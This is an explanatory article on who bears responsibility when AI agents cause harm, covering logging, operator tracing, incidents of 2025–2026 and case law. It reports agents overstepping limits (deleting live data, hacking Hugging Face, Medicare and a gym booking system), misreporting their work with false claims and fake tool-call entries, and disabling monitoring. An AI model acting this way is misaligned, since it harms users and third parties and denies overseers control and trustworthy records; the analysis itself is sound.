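| Permission rule, wording of any prompt, and the answer | Whether a person made an informed choice | Deployer |
| Identity and permissions of the credential | What the agent could do, and who allowed it | Deployer; storage provider |
| Command received and its result | What actually happened to the volume | Storage provider |

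The log should identify the credential without storing the secret key, or anyone who can read the log could steal the key. It should also record both the model's original call and the command the harness sent. A call to the editing tool, for example, might look harmless even though the harness changed five passages instead of one. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* recommends giving the model a list of the changes after each edit, and investigators could use the same list.

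These records cover the run but not what each company knew beforehand. To establish that, investigators would need test results, customer complaints and earlier warnings, which companies may have little reason to disclose unless the law requires it. Hu and colleagues add that developers often combine tools and agents without documenting which parts depend on which others. A complete log of the run would not supply that missing documentation.

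### Tracing an agent to its operator

When the victim is an outsider, even the deployer may be unknown. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the necessary evidence is split between the victim and the model vendor. The victim's records show what the agent did but not which account was behind it. The vendor's logs link accounts to inputs and outputs but don't show what the agent did outside the vendor's systems.

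They propose connecting the two with a "canary", a distinctive piece of content. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it, notes the time, and then asks model vendors to search their logs from around then. A vendor that finds the canary can identify the session and the account.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, a unique reference number is enough. In the tests, the search recovered every number planted in a conversation or in a response from a test server. But ordinary processing can remove the number, for instance when a program summarises a web page before the model receives it. A malicious operator can also remove it by having a program rewrite everything the agent reads.

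For those cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of properties that survive rewording, such as a conversation's topic and tone. When each conversation had five properties and a match required at least three, the method found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. For web pages, where a match required at least four, it found 96.9% of marked pages and wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. If 1,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time, false-match rates like these would produce about 15 wrong matches for conversations and 106 for web pages. The method therefore gives investigators a list of sessions to examine, and suspending every account on it would be reckless.

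An operator who knew which properties might be used could reduce detection of conversations to 19.2% by rewriting them. In a version with nine properties, however, rewriting reduced detection only to 84.7% and removed about a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages. The method doesn't work for operators who run a model on their own machines, because there is no vendor's log to search. Where it does work, it identifies an account, so investigators still have to find out whether the operator, the model developer or someone else caused the harm.

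### The responsibility tensor

Hu and colleagues propose putting the results of such investigations into a "responsibility tensor". A tensor is an array of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Theirs has one dimension for the parties, one for the harms, and one for kinds of responsibility. They discuss eight kinds: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Each entry, R[p, ω, d], is a number from 0 to 1 for party p, harm ω and kind d. A party's overall responsibility for a harm is the weighted sum

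ρ(p, ω) = Σ_d w_d × R[p, ω, d]

where the weights w_d add up to 1.

Suppose an investigator considers only law and practice, and gives the deployer of the storage agent 0.6 for law and 0.2 for practice. If law has a weight of 0.7 and practice 0.3, the deployer's responsibility is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Swapping the weights gives 0.32, even though the deployer did the same things.

There is no agreed way to set those weights. Hu and colleagues would leave them to each field's rules, and argue that writing them down at least makes disagreements visible. The entries also depend on human judgments about each party's duties and what it should have foreseen. Causal contribution, κ, is easier to investigate through reruns, but the investigator still has to decide what each party could reasonably have decided instead.

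Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail. The monitors beat random guessing by a wide margin, so they could be useful for stopping a run early. But a step that predicts failure may not have caused it. In web tasks, for example, a poorly aimed search query had a risk score of 0.510. Hu and colleagues attribute the query to the skill developer (the maker of an add-on for the agent), who hadn't specified where the agent should search. The model might have produced the same query with better instructions, and we can't rule that out from the risk score.

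The easiest input to obtain is a list of which party developed, deployed or maintains each component. Even without the other inputs, investigators could use it to decide whom to question.

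## How blame was divided in real incidents

After an incident, the people and companies involved usually give their own accounts of who was at fault before anyone has rerun the agent. Those accounts are easier to assess alongside a list of who controlled each part of the system.

| Incident | What the agent did | Model | Harness | Credential | Tool or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | Supplied through Replit | Replit | Access through Replit's platform | Database on Replit's platform |
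| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume | Anthropic | Cursor's maker | PocketOS created it; Railway set its powers | Railway |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hacked a government website | OpenAI | OpenAI | None needed | Australian government |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacked another company | OpenAI | OpenAI | Agents used stolen credentials | Hugging Face |
| Gym booking, reported August 2026 | Cancelled a stranger's place | Anthropic | OpenClaw, run by the user | User's access to the booking system | Supplier of the booking software |

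### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X. The agent was Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it decided "entirely on its own initiative", in Crane's words, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

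The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent a `volumeDelete` command, and within nine seconds Railway's service had deleted the volume that held the live customer data. The deletion also removed the volume's backups, leaving PocketOS with a copy that was three months old.

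The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, although news reports disagree about the date. Crane wrote in a post on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry gives the same date. However, Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the incident.

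On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane called the loss "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He thought Railway's failure was arguably worse than Cursor's because Railway's design exposed every customer with live data on the platform. He said he would write separately about the model's responsibility, but stressed that PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could tell him he should have bought a better one.

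Crane complained that Cursor's maker advertised protection against destructive commands, while the agent's instructions were only text that the model could disregard. Anthropic draws the same distinction between an instruction in a prompt and a deny rule that the harness enforces. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, or whether anyone had approved this one. That makes it hard to tell whether Cursor's permission check failed or PocketOS had allowed the command.

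### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presented this reply as testimony, with the agent "on the record, in writing".

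*Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, argues that a model cannot confess. The rules were in the model's input, so it could list the ones it had broken without being able to explain why it had issued the call.

Parts of the reply can still be checked. A log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. It would not show that the model had guessed wrongly about staging, which is the only part of the reply that would explain the call. The reply also quotes a rule against destructive git commands, which manage versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent was applying the rule too broadly, and its reply is weak evidence for Crane's claim that the agent had violated every safety rule it was given.

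### Railway's response and Crane's critics

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later, in a statement to ABC News, he attributed it to a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old endpoint (an address that accepts commands) that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. He named the agent, the customer's token and Railway's own service as contributing causes, but by calling the agent a "customer AI" he treated it as PocketOS's rather than Railway's.

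Abdelwahab gives Railway's fuller account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API that week. Abdelwahab writes that tokens with narrower access existed, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

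Crane had claimed that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. The Daily WTF's writer created a token to check, and found that the narrowest kind was limited to a single environment but could do anything within it. Both sides were therefore partly right. PocketOS's token had more access than it needed, but Railway offered no token that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live system, even the narrowest suitable token could have deleted the live volume.

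The backups had also survived. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and the old endpoint had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Cooper said his team restored the data within 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. By then, PocketOS had spent two days working from the three-month-old copy, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

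Abdelwahab describes the agent in two incompatible ways. He writes that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do. The second description resembles the token argument, but it doesn't help Railway. If bad deletions are normal for such a machine, Railway should have expected them, since it had promoted a service for AI agents the day before. Railway can reply that this service offers agents a fixed set of tools, and that the agent bypassed it by using the older API.

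Many programmers blamed Crane. The Daily WTF calls the loss "also a PocketOS failure", because the company left a powerful key where an agent could find it and relied on one provider for both its data and its backups. It also questions whether Railway should have asked for confirmation, since most cloud providers treat a valid key as enough proof that the caller intends the request. It accuses the PocketOS team of switching off Cursor's protections, citing a documented exception for outside tools that the customer has pre-approved. But the agent sent its request with an ordinary shell command, so that exception may not have applied.

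*AI didn't delete your database, you did* asks Crane why he had an endpoint that could delete his whole database, and compares it to a self-destruct button on a car's dashboard that a toddler is bound to press. The comparison is unfair to Crane in one respect, because Railway built the endpoint. One reader made a similar point and blamed PocketOS only for trusting its suppliers. The post's author also admits to once deleting the main copy of an employer's code. A colleague restored it the same day, and the author's punishment was to write a script to prevent a repeat.

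Blame also softened at PocketOS once the data was recovered. On Saturday, Crane was "appalled by Railway's response" and had contacted lawyers. After the recovery, he praised Cooper for stepping in quickly and wrote that he had always loved Railway's tools, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. The recovery did not change the facts about the token or the endpoint on the day of the deletion, so his change of tone reflects his final losses more than who caused them.

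ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware said it had seen no statement from either. Railway restored the data and repaired its API, while PocketOS and the rental companies bore the cost of the emergency work. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's mentions compensation.

### Replit's acceptance of fault

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent ran its commands anyway.

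This agent, too, wrote a fluent and apologetic account of its mistake. In text that 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces, it said it had "panicked" on seeing what looked like an empty database. But it also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, and he recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation between test and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. He said the agent had deleted the data, but all these changes were to the software around the model, and they would protect customers even if the model kept producing the same bad calls.

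Cooper's first reaction was almost word for word the same as Masad's, but Cooper could also point to a customer's AI and token. Replit had supplied both the agent and the platform it ran on, so Masad had no other vendor to blame. He could still have blamed Lemkin for giving an experimental agent access to live data, but he didn't. Lemkin took some responsibility, telling Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data. The data had been recovered by then, which made it easier for both men to be generous.

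### When the model developer runs the agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and started the runs, so there was no separate deployer or user to share the blame. According to California's legal complaint against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (reported in IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

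OpenAI's public explanation emphasised what the models did. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes an August post in which OpenAI warned that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". When California sued in November, an OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

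California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, emphasised the configuration and the people who chose it. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which he blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That discovery may be evidence of a continuing problem, but not of what OpenAI knew in July. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

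Under both explanations, OpenAI is responsible, but for different kinds of failure. If the cause was the models' behaviour, OpenAI ran into a hard research problem that its competitors share. If the cause was the configuration, it neglected precautions it could have taken with existing methods. OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack is compatible with Bonta's charge, since a person can carelessly create a danger without directing an attack.

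Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also favours configuration as the explanation. He compares a model to "a brain in a vat" and writes that the harness gives it the tools to affect the world. OpenAI had deliberately made this harness permissive to see what the models could do. He argues that ordinary network monitoring and better harness engineering should be considered before any explanation based on the models' aims. This is good advice on prevention but an incomplete account of causes, because a permissive harness does not determine which commands a model will send. In AISI's simulated security test, models differed widely in how often they attacked out-of-scope targets.

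Haldar's other complaint is that the agents put fake tool calls into the record of their work to make their results look legitimate. Investigators who use such a record to assign blame may be relying partly on false entries written by the agent, so he recommends a separate log that the agent cannot alter.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during misconfigured evaluations. Meta also had an incident during testing, which it attributed to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor. "Misconfiguration" suggests a specific mistake that someone can correct, which is more reassuring than a model that seeks out targets by itself, and Meta's explanation also places the mistake with another company. But a wrong setting only made the breach possible, and the model still had to produce the commands. A developer that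 hires a contractor is also still responsible for choosing that contractor and deciding which model to hand over.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its earlier runs. The company found that on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending had hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

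An OpenAI spokesperson said "our models took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also described the agent as the one acting, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

Albanese also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, at least 29 days later, using a mailbox for security tips from the public. No model caused this delay. People at OpenAI were responsible for telling the agency once they knew about the breach, whatever explains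 the agent's behaviour in June.

The Australian government also had delays. The agency's security staff first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. The portal was also outdated, and OpenAI's agent exploited a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without an account or password. It was the government's job to repair the flaw, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

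### The gym booking

In another Australian case, which became public in August 2026, an ordinary user asked an agent to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, identifies him as Andrew, an employee of an AI company. The agent combined Anthropic's Claude with OpenClaw, a free open-source harness that Andrew ran himself, so no single vendor had sold him the whole agent.

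The agent first reported that it had booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, when Andrew told the agent to undo this, it replied that it could not and that the other member would have to rejoin at the back. Andrew then had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw.

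Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* lists the user, the software developer, the model provider and the operator of the vulnerable system as possibly responsible. Anthropic declined to comment, and the supplier said it does not discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. According to IBTimes UK, the weakness was in the booking software, which never checked whether a cancellation came from the member who made the booking.

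This flaw explains why the cancellation worked, but not why the agent attempted it. Andrew had only asked a question, much as the employee in the vol-204 example had only asked for some free storage. His second request is harder to excuse, because by then the agent had told him that it had got around the gym's booking limit, and he kept using it on the same system. The person who lost the place had made none of these choices, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone explained the cancellation to them.

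### Which incidents become public

In the incidents where the repair is known, companies and agencies mostly fixed the parts they controlled, whatever they had said about who was at fault. Cooper spoke of a customer's rogue AI and then changed Railway's API. Albanese criticised OpenAI, and his government began moving the portal's data. Such a repair is good evidence that whoever made it could have prevented the loss, but weaker evidence that they were to blame, since the danger may have become obvious only afterward.

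The explanations also tended to suit the people who gave them. Railway mentioned the customer's agent, Crane his suppliers, and Meta its contractor. Replit's chief executive, Masad, accepted fault, which fits this pattern if he did so because he had no other vendor to blame, but one case cannot establish that. He may have been quicker to apologise than the others, or Replit may have had a stronger commercial reason to reassure its customers.

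The published cases are not a representative sample. In August, news outlets called the gym booking Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack, but the Medicare breach had already happened in June and the public did not hear of it until September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report. If the unpublished incidents had different causes from the published ones, conclusions about whether models or configurations are usually at fault could change.

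News reports can also attribute part of a system to the wrong company. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and credits Cursor with safeguards that Railway introduced. A reader relying on that article would think one vendor had supplied both the harness and the storage, as Replit had, and would judge Railway's references to a customer's AI very differently.

The cases also don't show how often agents cause harm, because they don't include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI's review is a partial exception. It found 80 incidents in billions of evaluation and training runs, a rate below one in ten million. But the review could count only the incidents it detected, and test runs are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it can reach live customer data, as the one at PocketOS could.

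## Fault, agency law and intent

A model can't pay damages or go to prison, so a court has to attribute a harmful tool call to a company or a person. Courts mostly do this with case law and statutes that predate AI agents. These rules vary by country, and most of the disputes so far are American.

### Negligence

A claimant who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out the state's general rule, which covers injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing one's property or person.

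The breach of duty is a human decision, such as shipping a harness that runs deletions without asking for confirmation. The claimant doesn't have to show that the model acted, so the argument that the model only produced tokens is no defence. That argument may even help the claimant, because a company that believes its model only predicts text has good reason to check the text before running it.

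Outsiders can find it difficult to establish duty and loss. The car rental companies that used PocketOS's software had probably never dealt with Cursor's maker or Anthropic. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A judge in a case like PocketOS's might have to decide whether deleted bookings are damaged property or only lost income.

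On breach, American lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a company faces a 3% chance each year of a wrongful deletion costing $3 million, an expected loss of $90,000. A permission prompt costs $20,000 a year in delays. If employees read every prompt and refuse the bad ones, leaving it out is careless. If they approve 19 out of 20 without reading, the prompt saves only $4,500 a year, and the company could reasonably do without it. A 48-hour undo period costing $30,000 might still be worthwhile, since it works even when nobody reads the prompt, provided that someone notices the loss in time.

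Claimants rarely have such figures. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that a claimant would have to establish what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing an advanced model, although developers themselves cannot verify that a model pursues the aims they intended. The defendant also holds most of the evidence. Industry practice is still developing, and following it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that would have brought storm warnings, even though few tugboat companies supplied them.

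Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that without examining the vehicle's data. The inference is harder to draw when several companies each controlled part of an agent. A claimant might cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him use the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, because he had been unconscious and couldn't know which of them had hurt him. However, a company that chose its own vendors and kept its own logs is better able than that patient to find out who caused the harm.

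### Foreseeability after the incidents of 2026

A defendant is usually liable in negligence only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, but the exact course of events need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a harness maker might not foresee that an agent would find a key in an unrelated file, but it could foresee that an agent with a shell might destroy data.

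The incidents of 2026 make it harder for companies to claim that they couldn't foresee such harm. After PocketOS, a vendor that ships an agent with no protection against deletions can hardly say that the danger was unknown. But courts judge people by what they knew or should have known at the time, so a report published in October does not show what a company could foresee in July. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Weil thinks it isn't clear that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards, given what the company knew and the value of the test.

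Companies also know different things. A model developer that has reviewed billions of runs knows about failures that a small deployer has never encountered, but the deployer may be the only one that knows its storage key can delete live bookings.

A model developer can use part of the token argument to contest causation, by saying that other companies decided to execute the text. This defence would be reasonable if somebody connected the model to a dangerous machine against the developer's advice. It is weak if the developer trains the model to call tools and advertises that ability, because the developer then intended the output to be executed.

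### Authority and ratification

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes computer programs from this definition. It describes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly. This position is largely consistent with the token argument that the model is not a legal actor, but it leads to the opposite practical conclusion. If a program is only an instrument, what it does counts as the act of whoever uses it.

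Courts may borrow agency rules by analogy. A human agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. An assistant told to "free up some storage" could reasonably delete temporary files, but not a month of customer bookings. To apply this rule to software, a court would have to replace the agent's belief with what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

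Under apparent authority, a principal is bound if its own conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had authority. A storage provider that receives a deletion command with a valid key could argue that the company created that belief by issuing the key. This argument doesn't depend on what the model understood. It is weaker if the provider led customers to think the key allowed less than it did, as Crane claimed Railway had.

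A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. In the gym case, the user rejected the cancellation by telling his agent to undo it. But if he kept the classes that the agent had booked beyond the gym's limit, knowing how it had obtained them, that would look much more like ratification.

American legislators have dealt with software more directly in contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A company whose agent orders a larger storage plan cannot avoid the bill merely because no employee read the order, although it may have other defences, such as mistake.

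### Why employer liability does not reach software

An employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*. According to Weil, if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable without proof that it had been careless.

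The rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong doesn't apply to an AI agent. Software is not an employee and owes nobody a legal duty, so it commits no wrong for which the company could be liable. The victim then has to prove that the company or its staff were careless. A company can therefore be harder to sue when it gives a job to software instead of a person. Here the token argument fits the law quite well, since the model is not a wrongdoer under either.

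Weil considers how employer liability might apply if the law gave AI systems duties of care. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm by being too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face resembled the rough bouncer, because they pursued the high test score that OpenAI had set as their goal. If a model instead pursued an unintended goal acquired in training, its developer would probably escape this kind of liability. That would be awkward, because the developer did the training and a victim would have to prove which goal the model had pursued.

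### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot avoided these difficulties by treating the chatbot as part of the company's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

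Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The claimant, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He won $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies), which interest and fees raised to $812.02.

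Air Canada said it would comply. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The chatbot had only produced text, and the customer who acted on it was the one harmed. If a company is liable for misleading text that a customer reads, it will have trouble defending a destructive tool call by arguing that the model only produced text. But the decision does not settle what counts as reasonable care for an agent. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little evidence of care to consider.

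### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the disputed legal agent is a software company, not its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and never got one. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

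Workday argued that it only supplied software to employers, which made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's lawsuit to continue. American employment laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet that only applies a filter the employer has chosen. She wrote that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut the discrimination laws. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his claim that Workday was an employment agency.

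In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated. The reasoning also relies on the wording of employment statutes, so it doesn't make every vendor its customer's legal agent. If other courts adopt it elsewhere, a vendor whose product makes a customer's decisions would be more exposed to liability than one whose product follows fixed rules. That would favour harness makers whose gates apply the deployer's rules literally over vendors whose models decide what to approve.

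### Intent and computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Victims can also sue under it. If a person orders an agent to break into a rival's system, the person supplies the intent, and it doesn't matter that a model wrote the commands. But OpenAI says that no human directed the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Weil calls the statute's wording "language written for human intenders". There is no reported decision on how the CFAA applies when no human meant the intrusion.

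A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI intentionally ran agents with hacking skills, but running them in what the company believed was an isolated environment is different from intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. A court could also treat the agents' persistence as evidence of intent and attribute that intent to the company, as Gervais and Nay suggest for some civil claims. Doing so in a criminal case would be bold, because a person could go to prison for an intention that nobody had. The law firm Shumaker expects the same difficulty under other statutes that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends".

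Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in contract law in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange, which then reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the trader had known of the mistake. The programs had no knowledge, so the court considered what the trader's programmer had known and believed, and found that he hadn't known of any mistake. The court stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. Its method works less well for a language model, because no programmer wrote the step that caused the harm, and the same input can produce different outputs.

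In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI systems' behaviour against objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than by intent, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. This would work for compensation but is less suitable for hacking offences, because legislators required intent partly to protect people who cause a breach by accident.

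### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A court also has to decide who accessed a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser whose AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep out of password-protected pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stay away, tried to block Comet, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity.

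The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the judges relied on an earlier Supreme Court case for the meaning of "access", which is to enter a computer system or a part of one. They then reasoned in steps, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

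1. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers did not.
2. Receiving pictures and sending instructions to the Assistant did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers.
3. The Assistant could not have accessed them on Perplexity's behalf, because the statute covers access by a person, and the Assistant is a tool.
4. The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

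The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. Since this was a ruling on a temporary order, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on these claims.

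Perplexity argued, in a defence similar to the token argument, that its servers only sent instructions and a program on someone else's computer carried them out. The court accepted this for one word in one statute, but it attributed the access to the user, not the browser. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims".

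Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks how the ruling affects users. According to the opinion, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, so a shopper whose agent ignores those terms might be in breach of contract. Goldman also warns that a provider may become the relevant actor if it helps its users too much, and that nobody knows how much is too much.

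The reasoning does not help OpenAI much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI started the runs itself and there was no outside user to treat as the one who accessed the computers. OpenAI would have to argue that it lacked intent. In the gym case, the agent's user ran OpenClaw himself and would probably count as the person who accessed the booking system. But he had only asked whether he could move up the waiting list, so it would be hard to prove that he intended unauthorised access.

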